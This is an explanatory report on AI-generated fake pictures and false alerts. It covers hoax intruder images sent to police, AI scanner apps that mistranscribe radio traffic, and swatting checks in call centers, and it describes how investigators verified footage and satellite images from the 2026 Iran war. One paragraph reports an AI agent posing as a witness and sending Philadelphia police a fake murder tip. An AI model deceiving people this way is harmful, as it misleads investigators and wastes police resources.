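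- In Brown County, Ohio, the sheriff's office reported two false home invasions within 24 hours. WCPO's *'Very concerning TikTok trend'* reports that two juveniles face criminal charges over them.
- In Ireland, a news report in the AI Incident Database quotes the national police as having made emergency deployments "on a number of occasions" to burglaries that had not happened.

A case from Elyria, Ohio, in December 2025 shows how a fake picture can lead to a report that sounds like eyewitness testimony. A restaurant employee used ChatGPT to make a picture of a surveillance monitor on which masked people were robbing the cashier, and a colleague sent it to the owner. News 5 Cleveland's *Elyria Police responded to a reported restaurant robbery* (2025) quotes the owner's call: "We are being robbed at this point. I'm watching the camera right now." He was actually looking at a still picture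 from his cook, as he mentioned later in the call. Every officer on shift went to the restaurant, where one of them asked the customers, who were eating, and learned that they had not seen a robbery.

The caller was a real restaurant owner, frightened and telling the truth as he knew it, and the picture looked like one from his own camera system. A police captain said afterwards that he "did the right thing" by calling. The dispatcher could have asked whether he had opened the camera feed himself, but holding back the officers while somebody examined the picture would have been reckless.

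Marcus, in *Woman admits to using AI to create fake rape story*, describes a case in St. Petersburg, Florida, in which the person who made the fake picture also made the false report. On October 7, 2025, a woman told police that a man had broken in and attacked her, and in a second call she said that he had sexually battered her. She showed officers a photograph of the supposed attacker, and a detective recognized the style from the online trend. Police then found the picture, apparently made days before the alleged attack, in a deleted folder, and the woman admitted that she had lied. She pleaded no contest, and the court gave her probation and a fine.

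The detective's recognition of the trend was a good reason to look more closely, but it was weak evidence on its own. A real victim might also have a photograph of a stranger on a couch, so if police dismissed reports because a picture looked like the trend, they would fail some people who had been attacked. The file's date was much stronger evidence, since a photograph taken days before an attack cannot show it.

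A police official told Good Morning America that "we have to handle every situation like it's a potential real situation". The threshold rule supports this when deciding whether to send anyone, since a life may be at stake and sending a car uses fairly few resources. That alone doesn't justify arriving at top speed and breaking down the door. Driving fast through daytime traffic endangers other people, and the police in Yonkers, New York, warned that officers might rush in to seize a nonexistent intruder while the family is at home. Each further step has its own *C*, and the officers can ask for stronger evidence before they take it.

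### False alarms from AI alert apps

In July 2026, an app that uses AI to turn police scanner traffic into crime alerts told users that someone had shot and injured an officer in Waco, Texas. The police had been holding a training exercise. A police spokesperson quoted in KXXV's *Waco police warn residents about AI-generated crime alerts* said the app had merged traffic from a back channel with traffic from the main one. The alert was false even though nobody had faked anything, because the app attached genuine radio traffic to an event that had not happened, much as a false caption does with genuine footage.

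CrimeRadar, one of these apps, admitted that its system had transcribed "show me out at" as "shooting at". Audacy reports that officials at the affected school activated their plans for responding to a shooting. Police in Columbia, Missouri, complained that the same app had falsely reported the shooting of a 17-year-old downtown after transcribing radio traffic from other counties, according to ABC 17 News' *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025).

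Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO* describes several more inaccurate alerts from Colorado in 2025 and 2026. In Boulder, an app seems to have misheard "fire rider", the local term for a firefighter who travels in the ambulance, and reported an injured firefighter. In Frederick, an app reported a commercial fire that was another training exercise. A resident corrected the report in a comment: "I'm sitting in an office in that building and there is nothing going on."

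These apps get some reports right. CrimeRadar posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area in a single day, including accurate summaries of medical calls and of a fire beside a highway. But even a perfect transcript would be weak evidence of what happened, because dispatchers often speak before anyone has reached the scene. CrimeRadar tells users who open an alert that it is not an official report and that they should verify it, but someone who sees only a screenshot of the alert will miss that warning.

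False alerts can also prompt calls that look like corroboration. In the fall of 2025, the neighborhood network Nextdoor sent a false report of an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder, based on an old online post, and residents began calling the dispatch center. Calls prompted by the alert added no evidence, just as reposts of a single clip add none, so a dispatcher would have had to ask each caller what they had seen or heard themselves. Nextdoor has since added checks for alerts about mass shootings and wildfires, and lets local agencies flag errors on a map. The fire district that covers Frederick will hold its exercises on a channel the public can't hear.

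### How call centers check a report

Most guidance on false emergency calls is about *swatting*, making a hoax call to send armed police to someone's address. *Managing Swatting in Your Center* (2024), a poster for call centers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, begins with the principle that any call "should be treated as legitimate until proven otherwise". It then lists warning signs, such as a call that arrives on a non-emergency line or without caller ID, a caller whose manner doesn't fit the story, or an incident nobody else has called about. Call-takers can ask why there is no background noise, and repeat earlier questions to see whether the answers change. For likely targets, the center can store a phone number and a code word in its dispatch system.

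These checks work less well against the intruder prank, because the person who calls is honest.

| Check | Anonymous hoax caller | Relative fooled by a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Call the number back | Often fails, because the caller has used a disposable internet number or faked the caller ID | Reaches an honest person who knows only what the picture shows |
| Locate the phone | May reveal that the caller is nowhere near the scene | Confirms that the caller is elsewhere, which he would admit anyway |
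| Look for other callers | Useful for a supposed shooting in a crowded place | Little use for a private home |
| Ring someone at the address | May expose the hoax before officers arrive | Reaches the prankster, who may confess or keep up the joke |
| Send officers to look | Nearly always conclusive | Nearly always conclusive |

Callers can deliberately defeat several of these checks. APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, surveyed its members and industry contacts between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 766 who responded, 641 had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). Of them, 549 cited false caller ID as a barrier to verification, and 466 mentioned internet phone services. People who had dealt with swatting may have been more likely to respond,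 so the true share of affected centers could be lower. But another 60 respondents could not say how many incidents they had handled, because their centers didn't track them.

The survey also recorded 262 encounters with voices that call-takers believed were AI-generated because of a robotic tone, a flat rhythm or odd phrasing. This count may miss good synthetic voices, which would not sound robotic, and may include real people in shock, who may speak very flatly. The report found that many centers had no written procedure for swatting. APCO International's *What Public Safety Telecommunicators (PSTs) Need to Know About Swatting* recommends asking extra questions, following verification steps and telling a supervisor.

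Emergency centers can't always locate callers, even those who aren't trying to hide. In a report on the European emergency number 112, the European Commission found that only eight member states could confirm that the handsets of callers roaming from abroad send their position. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA) warns in *New documents* that many silent or abandoned calls may come from people in genuine danger, so a center that became too suspicious of strange calls would hang up on some of them.

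911 call-takers may soon receive pictures directly from callers. CISA's *Next Generation 911 Incident-Related Imagery Impacts 101* explains that new systems accept photos and video, which helps responders judge damage or a car crash. The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline warns that people could send manipulated pictures or live video. A call-taker can ask the sender to describe what is out of frame, or to walk to the window and film the street. These requests would catch someone using a picture taken from elsewhere more often than someone who had prepared a false story.

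During floods, fires and storms, the difficulty is mostly the number of reports. Some disaster agencies, including Germany's Federal Agency for Technical Relief, use *virtual operations support teams*, whose members monitor social media, work out where pictures come from and pass useful ones to the people running the response. A fake is harder to dismiss when the disaster is real. If a fifth of a town's streets are under water, a picture of a flooded street that is worthless as evidence still has a 20% chance of being right about that street. Responders have to choose which reports to act on, and a boat sent to an invented rescue is not available for a real one.

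During the Chinese floods of July 2026, police detained four people and penalized 23 others for making or spreading AI fakes about disasters. According to the AI-written summary in OECD's *China Detains and Penalizes Individuals for AI-Generated Flood Disaster Misinformation* (2026), the fakes disrupted emergency work in several provinces, but the summary gives no example of a rescue that went wrong.

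### Penalties for hoaxers

China has prosecuted this kind of hoax more visibly than most countries. On April 26, 2026, just before the May holiday, a video appeared to show the glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie Grand Canyon breaking and tourists falling from it. *净网专项行动* (2026), by the Chongqing broadcaster 视界网, cites a police ministry statement that worried people phoned the site to ask whether it was true. Police traced the video to a person surnamed Ma, who had generated it to gain followers. Global Times' *China’s MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that they took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma. Sixth Tone explains that this term can cover bail and other restrictions during an investigation as well as detention, though some accounts call the measures detention. A second person was detained for an AI-written article that falsely claimed a cliff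 elevator at Zhangjiajie had broken down and trapped tourists.

In another Chinese case, Sixth Tone reports that two people each got 13 months in prison after their company used AI in 2023 to make a video of a huge fire at an industrial zone, and that the maximum sentence for serious false reports of disasters is seven years. In Qinghai, a man sent his wife an AI picture of himself in the Yellow River to make her think he was attempting suicide. OECD's *Man Uses AI to Fake Suicide Photo, Triggers Emergency Response in Qinghai* (2026) reports that police launched a full-scale search, then detained him.

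American penalties have varied widely. Swatting is a felony in Ohio, and the two Elyria restaurant workers face that charge along with obstructing official business, while the woman in Maryland only had to make a donation. The difference partly reflects state law, and may also reflect how prosecutors judged people who meant to frighten a husband or a boss and did not call the police themselves.

Threats of punishment probably work best on pranksters like these, who send pictures from their own phones to people who know them. Such threats are much less likely to deter someone who posts from an anonymous account or hires a swatting service abroad. The Lancaster hoaxer has faced no known consequences. Punishing people who merely pass a picture on could also discourage them from reporting possible damage. Somebody who sees a picture of a broken bridge usually can't inspect it, and the railway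 would want to hear about it even if it is probably fake. In one Chinese case that Sixth Tone describes, police gave warnings to six people who had spread a false story.

The law also assumes that a person made the false report. In October 2026, *Officer* magazine's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reported that a model made by the AI company Anthropic had posed as someone who knew about an unsolved murder and sent the police a tip. Police officials later met with company representatives. Detectives can still test such a tip as they would any other, by asking for a detail that only a witness would know and comparing it with unpublished evidence.

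## How newsrooms and open-source investigators checked footage of the 2026 Iran war

Journalists covering the 2026 Iran war had to check much of what happened from a distance, because newsrooms could rarely send anyone to look at an airbase under missile fire. They relied on *open-source investigation* (OSINT), which means establishing facts from publicly available material such as posts, maps, satellite pictures and records.

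The war began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, several Gulf states and US bases in the region. Within about a week, BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, had found AI-generated videos and fake satellite images that together had hundreds of millions of views. One video, of missiles hitting Tel Aviv, appeared in more than 300 posts, and replies from X's chatbot Grok to some users described it as real. Another, which showed Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper on fire, had tens of millions of views.

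Israel and Iran had also fought for 12 days in June 2025. PolitiFact (2025) quotes Emmanuelle Saliba, who had traced the early tweets in the Pentagon hoax, calling that war the "first time we've seen generative AI be used at scale during a conflict". The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) coordinates a network of fact-checking organizations. Its *Israel-Iran war* (2025) counted 212 fact-checks about the 2025 war. In March 2026, EDMO's members published 665 about the new war, or 39% of their output, according to EDMO (2026). That is about 21 a day, up from about 12 a day in 2025, counting from the start of the fighting on June 13.

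### Payment for views

State-linked outlets posted some of the fakes, but many creators seem to have wanted money. X pays eligible users according to how many people see and react to their posts. Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, told BBC Verify that the rate might be $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, a fake with 20 million such views would earn $160 to $240. That is too little to pay a film crew, but someone who can generate a clip in minutes can post dozens.

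On March 3, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would stop paying users for 90 days if they posted an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without disclosing that it was made with AI, and permanently after a further offense. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) points out that these accounts could still post such videos. X planned to identify offenders through Community Notes, which are corrections that users write, and through traces that AI tools leave in files.

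The rule applies to few people because, according to CNN, most X users are outside the payment program. It also doesn't cover miscaptioned footage. Users' corrective notes may come too late. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* points out that more people may write notes during a crisis, but the algorithm that decides which notes are helpful stays the same.

### How much of the false material was AI-made

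Miscaptioned footage was probably still more common than AI-made footage, at least among the items that fact-checkers chose to examine. The Israeli Internet Association analyzed 592 fact-checks of the June 2025 fighting from 50 organizations in 23 countries. The Jerusalem Post reports that more than 70% of the false items used genuine material out of context, and that AI tools produced about a fifth.

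For the 2026 war there is only a much smaller count. *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) reports that the British charity Full Fact had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images by March 13. About a third of these items were AI-generated, but 23 items are too few to show that AI's share had risen. *Disinformation and War Propaganda in the Iran-Israel-US War* (2026) reports that the New York Times found more than 110 distinct AI-generated images and videos in the first two weeks, but that count covers only AI fakes, so it can't show what share of all fakes they made up.

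The share of items also differs from the share of views. EDMO's headline for June 2025 reported that AI-generated content led the false news for the first time, but it made up only about a fifth of the items in the Israeli analysis. Both could be true if a few AI videos drew large audiences.

On March 4, 2026, Chopra (2026) of the news agency AFP described video game footage, recycled pictures and AI-generated combat scenes circulating together. According to 404 Media, people had been posting the same three clips from the military game *Arma 3* at the start of each new conflict for a decade. A single video can also combine old footage with fakes, so an investigator has to check each clip separately. In October, Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) found old clips from Lebanon and Gaza in the same video as fakes.

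### Tracing the file

Investigators usually start by looking for the earliest copy of a clip, because people who repost clips often crop or compress them, which removes clues. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch*, from a network of European public broadcasters, gives two examples from June 2025. Radio-Canada reporters checking a cropped, blurry video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv found other copies that still had the logo of Veo, Google's video generator. Another video supposedly showed the June 22 American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, but Derek Bowler of Spotlight found a copy from June 18 that its creator had described as "Big explosion in a city | ai video".

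Footage posted before an event cannot show it, so finding an earlier copy can disprove a caption. But this test does not catch a fake video generated after the event. Spotlight estimates that investigators have about 30 minutes after news breaks before old, unrelated videos spread widely, and that this time is shrinking.

The next step is to contact whoever posted the earliest copy and ask where they were standing, what they filmed just before and after, and whether they will send the original file. People who only copied the clip usually can't answer. A hoaxer has to make up the answers, though he can now generate the extra footage too. Honest witnesses may not reply. The United Arab Emirates has strict rules on what people may publish, and according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, some well-known Germans in Dubai deleted material because they were unsure what was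 allowed.

If nobody replies, the account's history may help. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst in Israel, told PolitiFact (2026) that he had seen accounts change their identity to suit the latest crisis. But even a well-established account can post synthetic media. The official account of Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a 72-second video in which he appeared to speak Farsi, which he does not speak. Fact-checkers at Spain's public broadcaster found that the footage was real but the voice was AI-generated.

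Investigators then search for earlier uses of the footage by putting still frames into a *reverse image search*, which looks for matching pictures online. PolitiFact used one on a photograph that supposedly showed Hezbollah and the Lebanese army capturing towns in northern Israel, and found that Reuters had published it in May 2023 as a picture of a military exercise. A huge explosion that X users linked to the war had happened at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, China, in 2015.

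Searching for earlier copies of a video is probably the quickest way to expose recycled footage, but it helps much less with AI-generated video. A search for a newly generated video finds only reposts, as does a search for a genuine video filmed an hour ago.

### Working out the place and time

To geolocate a clip, an investigator lists features that don't move, such as a coastline, a minaret or a bend in a road, and searches maps and satellite images for a place where all of them appear in the same arrangement. Full Fact's *Viral clip shows Bangladesh coast not ships stuck in Strait of Hormuz* (October 2026) rejected a video of hundreds of ships because the shoreline did not match the strait. The video was filmed over Chittagong, in Bangladesh.

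The same method works on large objects. After posts claimed that Iran had sunk the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, PolitiFact compared the lines on the deck in the video with photographs of the real carrier and found that they did not match. Geolocation fails when nothing in the picture is distinctive. In June 2025, France 24 could not work out where Iranian television pictures of secret drone workshops were taken, so its reporters asked an expert on Iranian weapons whether the story was plausible, though his answer could not confirm that the pictures were authentic.

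Geolocation can expose a picture generated from scratch, because such a picture often shows a place that does not exist, as the Pentagon picture did. An AI edit of a real photograph is much harder to catch this way. Copeland's *AI-generated Iran war videos surge* shows a picture of an enormous explosion at a US base in Iraq, which someone made from a real photograph of a much smaller cloud of smoke. Geolocation would confirm the base, since only the explosion is false.

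A clip can come from the place its caption names and still show a different event. One viral clip supposedly showed the aftermath of a drone attack on the US embassy in Riyadh. The clip did come from Riyadh, but it showed an earlier car accident. Exposing this kind of false caption requires *chronolocation*, which uses shadows, weather, damage or the order of posts to work out when an image was taken.

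Shadows are useful because their length depends on the height of the sun:

shadow length = height of the object ÷ tan(angle of the sun above the horizon)

The sun over Tel Aviv peaks at about 50 degrees above the horizon on March 1 and about 81 degrees on June 20. A 10-meter lamp post on level ground therefore casts a shadow at least about 8.3 meters long on March 1, but only 1.5 meters long at midday in late June. If a video captioned as March 2026 shows a two-meter shadow beside that post, the caption is wrong. The video may come from the June 2025 fighting, since Hagin saw people recycle footage from it in this way.

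Investigators can't use shadows to check footage set at night, which includes many of the most dramatic missile videos. An AI edit of a real photograph also keeps the original's shadows, which will be almost right if the original was taken at the same time of year.

### Other footage and other people

Next, the investigator compares the clip with other footage and satellite pictures. A missile strike in a large city should be filmed from several angles and leave visible damage. In June 2025, the Swedish broadcaster SVT matched videos of strikes in Iran to damage in satellite images from the company Maxar (now Vantor). A single AI video will usually fail this comparison, but a fake may pass if the hoaxer has generated several angles or if no recent satellite picture is available.

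Flaws in a clip can be enough to reject it. *Fact check* (2026), published on March 4 by Germany's international broadcaster DW, examined a video of a missile hitting a building in Tel Aviv. The roof antennas fell before the missile arrived, and a neighboring building toppled onto another without damaging it. For the Belgian broadcaster VRT, Bram Vandendriessche judged that an older AI model had made a video of a rocket hitting the Burj Khalifa, because the debris and smoke looked like a cartoon. Better models make fewer such mistakes. PolitiFact suggests being suspicious of clips of eight seconds or less, because eight seconds is the longest clip the AI video generator Veo can produce, but an AI video of Dubai's airport on fire lasted 10 seconds.

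That airport video also shows why investigators ask people on the ground. DW noticed that the firefighters were not aiming at the fire and the airplane seemed to have an extra wing. These flaws suggested that the video was fake, but they did not show whether the airport was damaged. An airport spokesperson told reporters that an incident had caused minor damage to a concourse. Flights partly resumed on March 2. The airport had a commercial reason to play down the damage, but outsiders could see that passenger flights had resumed, which made it very unlikely that missiles had "ripped it apart", as one post put it.

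Asking the right person can also keep investigators from misreading good data. In June 2025, people posted screenshots from the flight-tracking site Flightradar24 that seemed to show cargo planes from China arriving in Iran with weapons. The company told France 24 that the positions over Iran were only estimates, which the site draws when a user clicks on a flight.

The investigator then has to decide what to publish and how confidently. DW labeled the airport video "Fake" but wrote only that it "appears to be AI-generated". This was sensible, because the evidence that the scene was false was stronger than the evidence of how the video was made. Alexios Mantzarlis, who founded the fact-checking outlet Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that journalists who cannot reach a place should be open about what they do and do not know, even before they have finished checking.

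### A radar station in the wrong country

On February 28, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar. A picture that seemed to prove it began to spread the next day. The *Tehran Times*, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that it presented as views of the radar before and after the strike. The post got more than 950,000 views, and the picture got millions across several languages.

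Investigators exposed a fake before-and-after comparison mainly by finding the picture the forger had started from. DW's *Fact check* (March 29, 2026) matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture of the US naval base in Manama, Bahrain, dated February 10, 2025. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, by the Australian news agency AAP, reached the same conclusion and noted that the images did not show Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar.

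BBC Verify also found three vehicles in exactly the same spots in the "after" picture as in the genuine one, although the pictures were supposedly taken a year apart. If each vehicle independently had a 10% chance of being in the same place again, perhaps because drivers had assigned spaces, all three would match only one time in 1,000. This overstates the evidence somewhat if the vehicles were out of use and never moved, because the matches would not be independent.

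DW also found that buildings changed shape between the two images, and Google's detection tool found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add to their pictures. Either finding alone would have been a good reason to reject the "after" image. The match with Google Earth also showed that the original was from a different country than claimed, and gave its real date.

None of this settled whether Iran had hit the radar, which Lead Stories' *Fact check* (2026) treated as a separate question. The fact check reported on March 3 that neither American nor Qatari officials had confirmed the strike, that no new satellite images showed it, and that the news articles it found only repeated the Guards' announcement. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, however, and BBC Verify had verified several videos of that attack.

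### How investigators expose fake satellite pictures

Satellite pictures are easier to fake convincingly than street scenes because few people know what a burning refinery looks like from orbit, and anyone can have an AI tool add damage to a real Google Earth image. Investigators can often find the same original image and check whether vehicles are in the same places in both. They also look for repeated damage. In one black-and-white picture of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery, the storage tanks matched the real layout, but every plume of smoke was at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied a single plume.

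Checking who posted an image matters as much as checking the image itself. The refinery picture came from an X account that used the name of MizarVision, a satellite intelligence company in Shanghai. The real company publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and had warned in February that accounts on X using its name were impostors. Chopra's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* describes another fake, which had gibberish coordinates printed on it. It supposedly showed that American and Israeli jets had bombed an aircraft silhouette that Iran had painted on the ground as a decoy.

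The best check is a genuine picture of the same place taken after the supposed event. After a militant attack, images spread that showed the civilian terminal at Niamey airport, in Niger, on fire. Vantor compared them with its own imagery and concluded that they were fake.

Genuine providers can also alter pictures, usually to hide something. In *OSINT Field Notes #13*, Strick (2026) describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of forest. For a similar site in Seoul, Naver Maps showed false forest and Google Earth showed a blur, but an archive by the mapping company Esri showed buildings and roads. Strick recommends comparing several providers, which works only if at least one has an unaltered picture.

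### Confirming Iran's own pictures

Iranian state-affiliated media also published high-resolution satellite pictures of damage to American bases. Reporters had good reason to be suspicious, because Iran had a motive to exaggerate and the *Tehran Times* had already shared a fake.

The Washington Post's *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* explains how its reporters checked 128 of these pictures. They first geolocated each one to confirm it showed the base named in the caption. Then they looked for the same damage in independent pictures from the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites. Where possible, they also used sharper pictures from the American company Planet Labs. Two outside specialists reviewed the results.

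The reporters verified 109 of the pictures and excluded the other 19 because the comparison was inconclusive. They found no sign of manipulation in any of them. They counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than the US government had acknowledged. They found ten of the structures only in a separate search of Planet's pictures, not in Iran's.

Sentinel-2 pictures can show that a large hangar has burned, but they are too coarse for counting small buildings because each pixel covers at least 10 meters by 10. A forger could therefore have added a few craters to a picture of a base that Iran had really hit without being caught by this check. To allow for this, the reporters counted only one damaged structure wherever they lacked a sharp picture, even if the Iranian picture seemed to show several, so their total is more likely to be too low than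 too high.

US Central Command disputed experts' description of the damage as extensive but gave no specifics. Some of the damage may have mattered little, since American forces can let a missile through if it is heading for something unimportant. The satellite pictures showed what Iran had hit but not how much this weakened the bases.

### When companies hold back their pictures

Commercial satellite images came out quickly in the first days of the war, but access then shrank in stages. Michigan Public's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026) reported on March 1 that the images already showed smoke rising from the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

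| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Planet delays its pictures of the region by 96 hours, then by 14 days. |
| April 4 | Planet announces that it will withhold pictures taken since March 9 until the war ends. |
| July 5 | A trade publication reports that Planet is restoring access. |
| July 13 | EU foreign ministers agree to delay Sentinel pictures of parts of the region by 24 hours. |
| November | Access to Planet's pictures is still incomplete. |

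The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026) is the source for the 96-hour delay, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) is the source for the July 5 report. Planet told its customers that it was acting at the US government's request. The Washington Post reported that Vantor had also complied with such requests, but Vantor told Shakil that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy (*Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, 2026).

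Even a short delay in satellite pictures matters when fakes spread within hours. The false radar picture appeared on March 1, and Lead Stories was checking it by March 3. With a 96-hour delay, a genuine picture of the site taken on March 1 would not have arrived until March 5. The European delay matters less because Sentinel-2 photographs a given place only every few days. Sentinel pictures normally come out within a few hours, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

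When companies are releasing no images, the lack of one is not evidence that a strike didn't happen. The same is true during a network blackout. DW argued that the lack of images also helped forgers, who could fill the gap with fakes.

The restrictions were a response to fears among officials and members of Congress that Iran was using commercial satellite pictures to choose targets. But Kevin O'Connell, who used to run the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that they worked, because Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the same places. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports his view that journalists and aid groups might lose access while America's adversaries kept it.

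The restrictions also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Abdel-Ghani (2026), in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes*, summarizes a New York Times opinion report on the consequences. Researchers could still see from European images where buildings had been destroyed, but found it harder to tell what the buildings had been or which weapons had hit them. Both details can be very important in a war crimes inquiry.

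The Post's investigation therefore relied on an unusual combination of sources. Kelevitch (2026) points out in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* that reporters learned about damage to American bases from the pictures of Iran, which had attacked the bases, and checked them against images from a European civilian program.

### Who does the checking, and how long it takes

Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify posted daily threads that debunked fake footage of the war and confirmed real footage. AFP's fact-checkers examined old videos that pro-Iranian accounts were using to exaggerate the damage from Iranian missiles. Other fact-checkers used Reuters' archive of dated photographs to identify recycled pictures.

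The Spotlight network shares work among public broadcasters. VRT handled the videos from Dubai, while Ireland's RTÉ studied Vantor's images of damage in Iran and Saudi Arabia. Several members together located the school in Minab using satellite images, signs in Farsi and eyewitness videos. Bellingcat and Human Rights Watch also preserve material for possible trials, which takes longer and requires more careful records.

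Fact-checking teams duplicate a lot of each other's work. BBC Verify, AFP, DW, AAP and Lead Stories all examined the false radar picture. The duplication has some value, since each serves a different audience and one team may catch another's mistake.

Checking footage takes much more labor than making a fake, which takes minutes. DW's March 4 article covered three claims and credits seven people as writers, contributors or editors, though they probably did not work on it full time. In March 2026, the 34 organizations in EDMO's count published an average of about 20 fact-checks each on the war, or two every three days. The Post's investigation, published in early May, covered pictures up to April 14. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, told the Reuters Institute that the limits on satellite pictures had "significantly delayed" verification.

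Fakes kept appearing long after the first weeks of the war. In mid-October, Full Fact's *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026) debunked a video of a missile hitting an aircraft in Riyadh.

### Preserving evidence for a court

A newsroom can correct a finding after publishing it, but a prosecutor may need the same video years later, when the post has disappeared and the defense disputes every step of the verification. The main guide for such cases is the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office released in 2020. It does not bind any court.

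The protocol advises investigators to save much more than the picture. For each item they should record:

- the web address, the page's source code, and an image of the full page with the date and time
- the media file itself, with any metadata (such as the camera model or time of recording) that it still contains
- the context, such as the uploader's name and the comments
- who collected the item, when, and from which computer and account
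- a *hash*, which is a short code that a program calculates from the file

Changing even one pixel will almost certainly change the file's hash. Investigators keep one untouched copy as evidence, analyze other copies, and log everyone who handles the original. They should also collect no more personal data than they need, and look for evidence against their theory as well as for it.

These records let an investigator show that a file has not changed since she saved it, but not that it was genuine to begin with, because an AI fake can be hashed too. The protocol therefore treats verification as a separate step, with checks on the source, the technical data and the content. The Reuters Institute notes that investigators now have to establish whether a picture is synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken.

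Fakes can be worth preserving too. X took down the account that impersonated MizarVision, so anyone who wanted to prove what it had posted would need a copy made before the takedown. A court might use the account's pictures as evidence that someone had tried to deceive the public about a refinery fire, though not as evidence that the fire happened.

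## Real events shown with fake pictures, and real pictures called fake

On February 2, 2026, a 95-meter bridge under construction fell into the Tongyu River in Jiangsu province, eastern China, killing five people. The next day someone posted a video on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that supposedly showed the collapse. It got more than 10,000 likes. A television station in Inner Mongolia shared the video and used parts of it in a news segment, then deleted its post. The collapse was real, but the video was probably AI-generated, according to *False*, a fact check by Annie Lab, a project at the University of Hong Kong.

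### How Annie Lab traced the bridge video

The checkers compared the viral video with surveillance footage of the real collapse that the outlet Jimu News had published. The arch bends inward as it falls in the viral video but not in the surveillance footage. The viral video also shows large ships on a wide channel behind the bridge, where satellite pictures show land, villages and a few small streams.

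A keyword search then turned up the likely source, a photograph of the bridge that the Shanghai Observer had published, apparently from the construction company's social media account. The photograph matches the video's opening frame, except that it doesn't show the channel. Someone had probably given the photograph to an AI tool that animates still pictures, and the tool added the water. This would also explain why the video shows bright daylight, as the photograph does, even though the bridge fell at 5:46 p.m., 16 minutes after sunset.

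When a hoaxer has animated a real photograph, investigators can sometimes find the original. They were lucky to find it in this case, because the company seems to have removed it from its account after the accident.

None of this is evidence against the collapse. If an editor had heard of it only through the video, learning that the video was fake should return her to roughly what she believed before she saw it. She might even become slightly more confident that the bridge fell, because people look for footage after a disaster, which gives hoaxers a reason to supply some. If someone made a fake after 30% of real collapses but only 10% of false rumors of one (both figures are invented), finding a fake would triple the odds that a bridge had fallen. A lack of genuine evidence would count against the collapse, but here investigators had the surveillance footage, the time of the collapse and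 five deaths.

The television station's mistake shows that a broadcaster's use of a clip is good evidence only if the broadcaster has checked the clip well. Picture agencies can make the same mistake. DW reports that AI-manipulated pictures from Iran reached the broadcaster RTL and the magazine *Der Spiegel* through reputable agencies. *Der Spiegel* had got them from three suppliers, but these did not corroborate one another, because all three had taken the pictures from the French agency Abaca Press, which had taken them from an Iranian agency called SalamPix. Many agencies have since blocked SalamPix or taken other steps.

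### The school strike in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an air strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Fake pictures of the aftermath soon appeared. One, shared on Facebook, seemed to show parents burying children wrapped in shrouds. In *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation*, Atkinson (2026) points out that framed photographs on two of the bodies showed the same girl. She traced the picture to an X user who admitted that it was AI-generated and said he had shared it "symbolically". The Iranian embassy in Austria published a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Eurovision News Spotlight reports that Google's detection tool identified the picture as made with Google's own AI.

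Without either picture, investigators could still show that someone had bombed the school. Amnesty International (2026) found a satellite picture from 10:23 that morning in which the school was intact. Human Rights Watch (2026) found damage to it in a picture from March 2, along with at least seven other impact sites in the neighboring Revolutionary Guard compound. Together, the Amnesty and Human Rights Watch pictures date the damage to within about two days, without relying on any witness or any photograph from Iran. A sharper picture from March 4 showed that at five of the sites, munitions had probably come through the roof before exploding.

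Witness accounts narrowed down the time of the strike. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), teachers began calling parents after hearing that Tehran had been bombed. One father picked up his 10-year-old son and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. The reporters got his story from another resident, so they checked its details against lists of the dead and rights groups' chronologies. They could not visit because Iran kept out most foreign journalists, and it had also shut down the internet on the first day.

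Some social media users had doubts about the strike because they did not know that Saturday is a school day in Iran. They argued that so many children would not have been at school that day. Others claimed that the Revolutionary Guard had taken responsibility, though no official source had said so.

### Who was responsible

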